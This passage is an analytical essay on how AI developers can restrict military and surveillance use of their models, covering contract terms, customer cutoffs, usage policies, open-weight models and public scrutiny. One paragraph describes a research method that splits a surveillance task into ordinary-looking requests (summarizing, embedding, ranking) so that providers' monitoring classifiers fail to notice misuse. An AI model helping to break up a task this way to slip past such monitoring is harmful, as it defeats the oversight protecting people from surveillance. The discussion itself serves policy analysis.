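In computer vision, thousands of people can publish a better tracking method, and none of them can stop the others. Only a few companies can build the strongest general models, so a limit they agreed on would cover much of the market, which no conference rule could do. Because there are so few of them, these companies are also easier to pressure. Hegseth's order applied one phrase to every AI contract in the department, and the company that refused it lost access to the largest military customer in the world. OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to all AI companies, which would make one contract the standard across the industry.

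Another difference is that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, whereas Duke could not recall the copies of its video. Anthropic writes that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Some policies support such cutoffs by explicitly prohibiting surveillance. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists it among prohibited purposes, along with tracking people's location without their consent.

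But a company has to notice misuse before it can act, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can notice it. In their method, one request summarizes some posts, another computes embeddings and a third ranks a short list, all of which look like ordinary office work. This is also a problem for OpenAI's assurance that its classifiers, the software that monitors requests, will let it verify that the department respects the company's red lines. OpenAI's staff inside the project may have a better chance of noticing misuse, since they could see what the summaries are for.

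Users who lose access can also turn to models that anyone may download. OpenAI's February 2025 report noted that the Chinese social media tool appeared to run on another developer's model, probably a version of Meta's Llama. Banning the accounts cut off the users' access to a coding assistant but did not disable the tool. Copies of downloadable models spread without control, as copies of datasets do, and a notice on a website cannot recall them.

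Contracts have no real counterpart in academic computer vision, where licenses mostly forbade commercial use and nobody enforced them. The Defense Department negotiated over single words, and OpenAI can terminate its agreement if the department breaks the terms, though it does not expect to need to. The right to terminate is useful only if OpenAI learns of a violation and would rather lose the customer than overlook it. The appeals court has also made it riskier for suppliers to write limits into contracts, by accepting that a supplier's restrictions can be a security risk. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might conclude that it is safer to say nothing about surveillance and rely on the law.

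Public scrutiny has worked faster for models than it did for datasets. MS-Celeb-1M had been online for almost three years before a newspaper asked who was using it, while OpenAI changed its contract language within days of the first complaints. But the newspaper could trace the dataset's users through their published papers, which outsiders can't do for a model on a classified network.
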